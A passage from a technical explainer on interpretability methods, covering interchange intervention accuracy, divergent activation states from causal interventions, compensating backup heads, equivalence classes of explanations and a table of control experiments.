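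Using only linear maps avoids the theorem, but only by assuming that networks store variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues can't justify that assumption formally, though they find it suggestive that the linear maps' scores rose with the model's accuracy. Even the linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the network's own accuracy, so part of the solution may have come from the maps. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off between flexibility and accuracy and never settled it. Reporting IIA for several maps of increasing flexibility would at least show readers how much of a score depends on the map.

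### States the network never produces

A swap is evidence about a network's normal computation only if the network could plausibly reach the altered state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that it often couldn't. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The source state is (1, 0) and the base state is (0, 1), both on the edge. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that, if the experimenter tries enough pairs, some swap will land outside the natural states whenever they form any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates.

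In tests, three intervention methods each produced altered states that were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. The methods were Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoders and adding the average difference between two groups of activations.

Grant and colleagues are careful not to conclude that these methods are invalid, because some divergence is harmless. If the next step multiplies the state by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 makes no difference. More generally, let ψ be the rest of the network and X a set of states. The harmless changes are

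```
N(ψ, X)  =  { v :  ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)  for every x in X }
```

Divergence can also be harmless when later layers respond only to the sign of a value, so that 3 and 30 have the same effect. But this depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer that the researcher wants to describe.

Pernicious divergence activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. That pathway can produce the predicted output, which raises IIA for the wrong reason. The subspace illusion is an example, because it relies on a dormant direction, which hardly varies in normal runs. Pernicious divergence can also change behaviour that the test doesn't measure. For instance, a swap might produce the right letter on multiple-choice questions but break the sentence that follows, which a test of the first token would miss.

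Harmless and pernicious changes are hard to tell apart. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows the true answer for a real network, so there are no labelled cases on which to check a proposed test. Distance from the natural states isn't enough to separate them, because large changes can be harmless and small ones can be pernicious. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a learned swap can activate a dormant pathway even though its change to the vector is no longer than the difference between the two original runs.

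Grant and colleagues propose reducing divergence by adding a counterfactual latent loss during training, which pulls the altered state towards natural states in which the variables already have the intended values. After swapping P = 9 into (1, 2, 3), for example, the state should resemble the one for (4, 5, 3), where P is 9 and the third digit is 3. With this loss, Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model produced less divergence at the same accuracy. A modified version, which penalises divergence only along the directions that carry the variables, improved performance on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks.

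They call this an initial solution. The loss doesn't identify which divergences are pernicious, and it needs inputs with the right combination of values, which may be rare or impossible. It also adds another training objective to the search, so the resulting site still needs independent tests.

High intervention strengths raise the same worry. A plain swap copies the value along a direction from a real run, so only the combination of that value with the rest of the vector can be new. A larger strength can push the value itself outside its natural range. PLOT's search allowed this, and Grant and colleagues cite experiments by Lindsey and colleagues that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

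The simplest check is to retest the chosen site with a plain swap. If later layers respond only to the sign of a value, IIA should barely fall. If the swap works only at high strength, it may depend on a pathway that natural values never activate, or the site may supply only part of the variable. For example, when three heads each supply a third of a variable, moving one head's output three times as far can produce the full change. A plain swap of all three heads together would test this second explanation.

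### Different explanations with the same score

Two sites can have the same IIA but different roles if later layers compensate for a change to one of them. McGrath and colleagues (2023, cited by Makelov and colleagues) found components that are normally inactive but take over when an earlier component is ablated. GPT-2 small has such backup heads for copying names. Suppose swapping one site would change the logit difference by 3, but a backup component cancels 2. Swapping a second site, which has no backup, changes it by 1. Both swaps have a net effect of 1, although the first site normally contributes three times as much.

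An experimenter can separate these cases by holding the later components at their base values during the swap. If the effect of the first site then rises from 1 to 3, the later components were compensating. The drawback is that the frozen and altered components may form a combination that never occurs naturally.

Sites that all score zero when tested alone can still matter, and some can matter more than others. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* searches the attention heads of layer 8 for the position of the repeated name. Each head alone had an IIA of 0, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20%, but the output of the whole attention block reached about 48%. Leaving out one head at a time showed which heads mattered most.

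Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can align with the same network. Finding a site for one causal model therefore doesn't rule out other models, and an experimenter should search for sites for those too.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a general account of this problem in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They ask researchers to state an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and to work out which explanations the available evidence can't distinguish. Those explanations form an equivalence class, and evidence can identify the class without showing which explanation in it is right.

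They also sort claims by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable there | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there changes refusal in the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
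| Counterfactual | For one prompt, a particular change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked in that run | It will work on other prompts |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) mostly belongs at the second level, and the quantity it estimates depends on the population of base/source pairs. Saying that a site "is" a variable is a stronger claim.

An experimenter can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with any change to its activations and directly measure what the output would have been. This qualifies the argument by Joshi and colleagues that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. It is harder to verify that the change to the activations altered only one variable.

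The equivalence class also depends on which inputs the experimenter tries. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which no method can separate if they always change together in the data. The same is true of the answer pointer and the answer token when the sources only reorder the colours.

### Controls that separate these cases

No single control covers all of these problems, so an experimenter has to choose controls for the explanations that are still plausible.

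| Control | Explanation it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace of the same size at the same place | The site works because it is large | Effects that only training can find |
| Same training at random sites | Training succeeds almost anywhere | Variables that really do have many sites |
| Same training on a model with random weights | The map supplies the algorithm | Dormant pathways that exist only in the trained model |
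| Full-component swap, and removal of the disconnected part | The swap uses a dormant pathway | Faithful directions in components that carry several variables |
| Plain-strength swap | The effect needs values outside the natural range | Unnatural combinations of ordinary values |
| New kinds of source prompt | The site carries a related variable | Variables that still change together |
| New names, formats and tasks | The map memorised its training data | Dormant pathways that work for all of these inputs |

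Sites that can't carry the variable, such as the token just before the amount in the Alpaca experiment, are especially useful for the random-site baseline. If training succeeds at one of these sites, success at another site is only weak evidence that the other site carries the variable.

For the random-model baseline, the experimenter trains a new map on the random network, because reusing the old map would test only whether the two networks share coordinates. The resulting score needs comparing with the score from always giving the most common answer, which can be well above zero. Makelov and colleagues' version randomises only the component under test. It is better suited to finding dormant pathways because the rest of the trained network remains in place. Comparing IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy also helps, because a map that scores higher than the network may be solving part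 of the task. This comparison is impossible if the experimenter has discarded every prompt that the network gets wrong.

The experimenter can test a site on new counterfactuals by training on one kind of source and testing on another. For example, they could fit the answer pointer on reordered colours and test it on prompts where the letters change too. This would reveal a site that carries the letter rather than the pointer.

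Held-out prompts should differ from the training prompts in whatever a map could have memorised. For IOI this means new names, since the flexible maps still scored well on new sentences with familiar names. A held-out task is a harder test. For example, an experimenter could fit a subspace for the answer pointer on the colour questions and apply it, without retraining, to science questions with four options. Memorised colours or prompts could not easily explain success, but failure would be less conclusive because the network might store the pointer in different directions for the two kinds of question.
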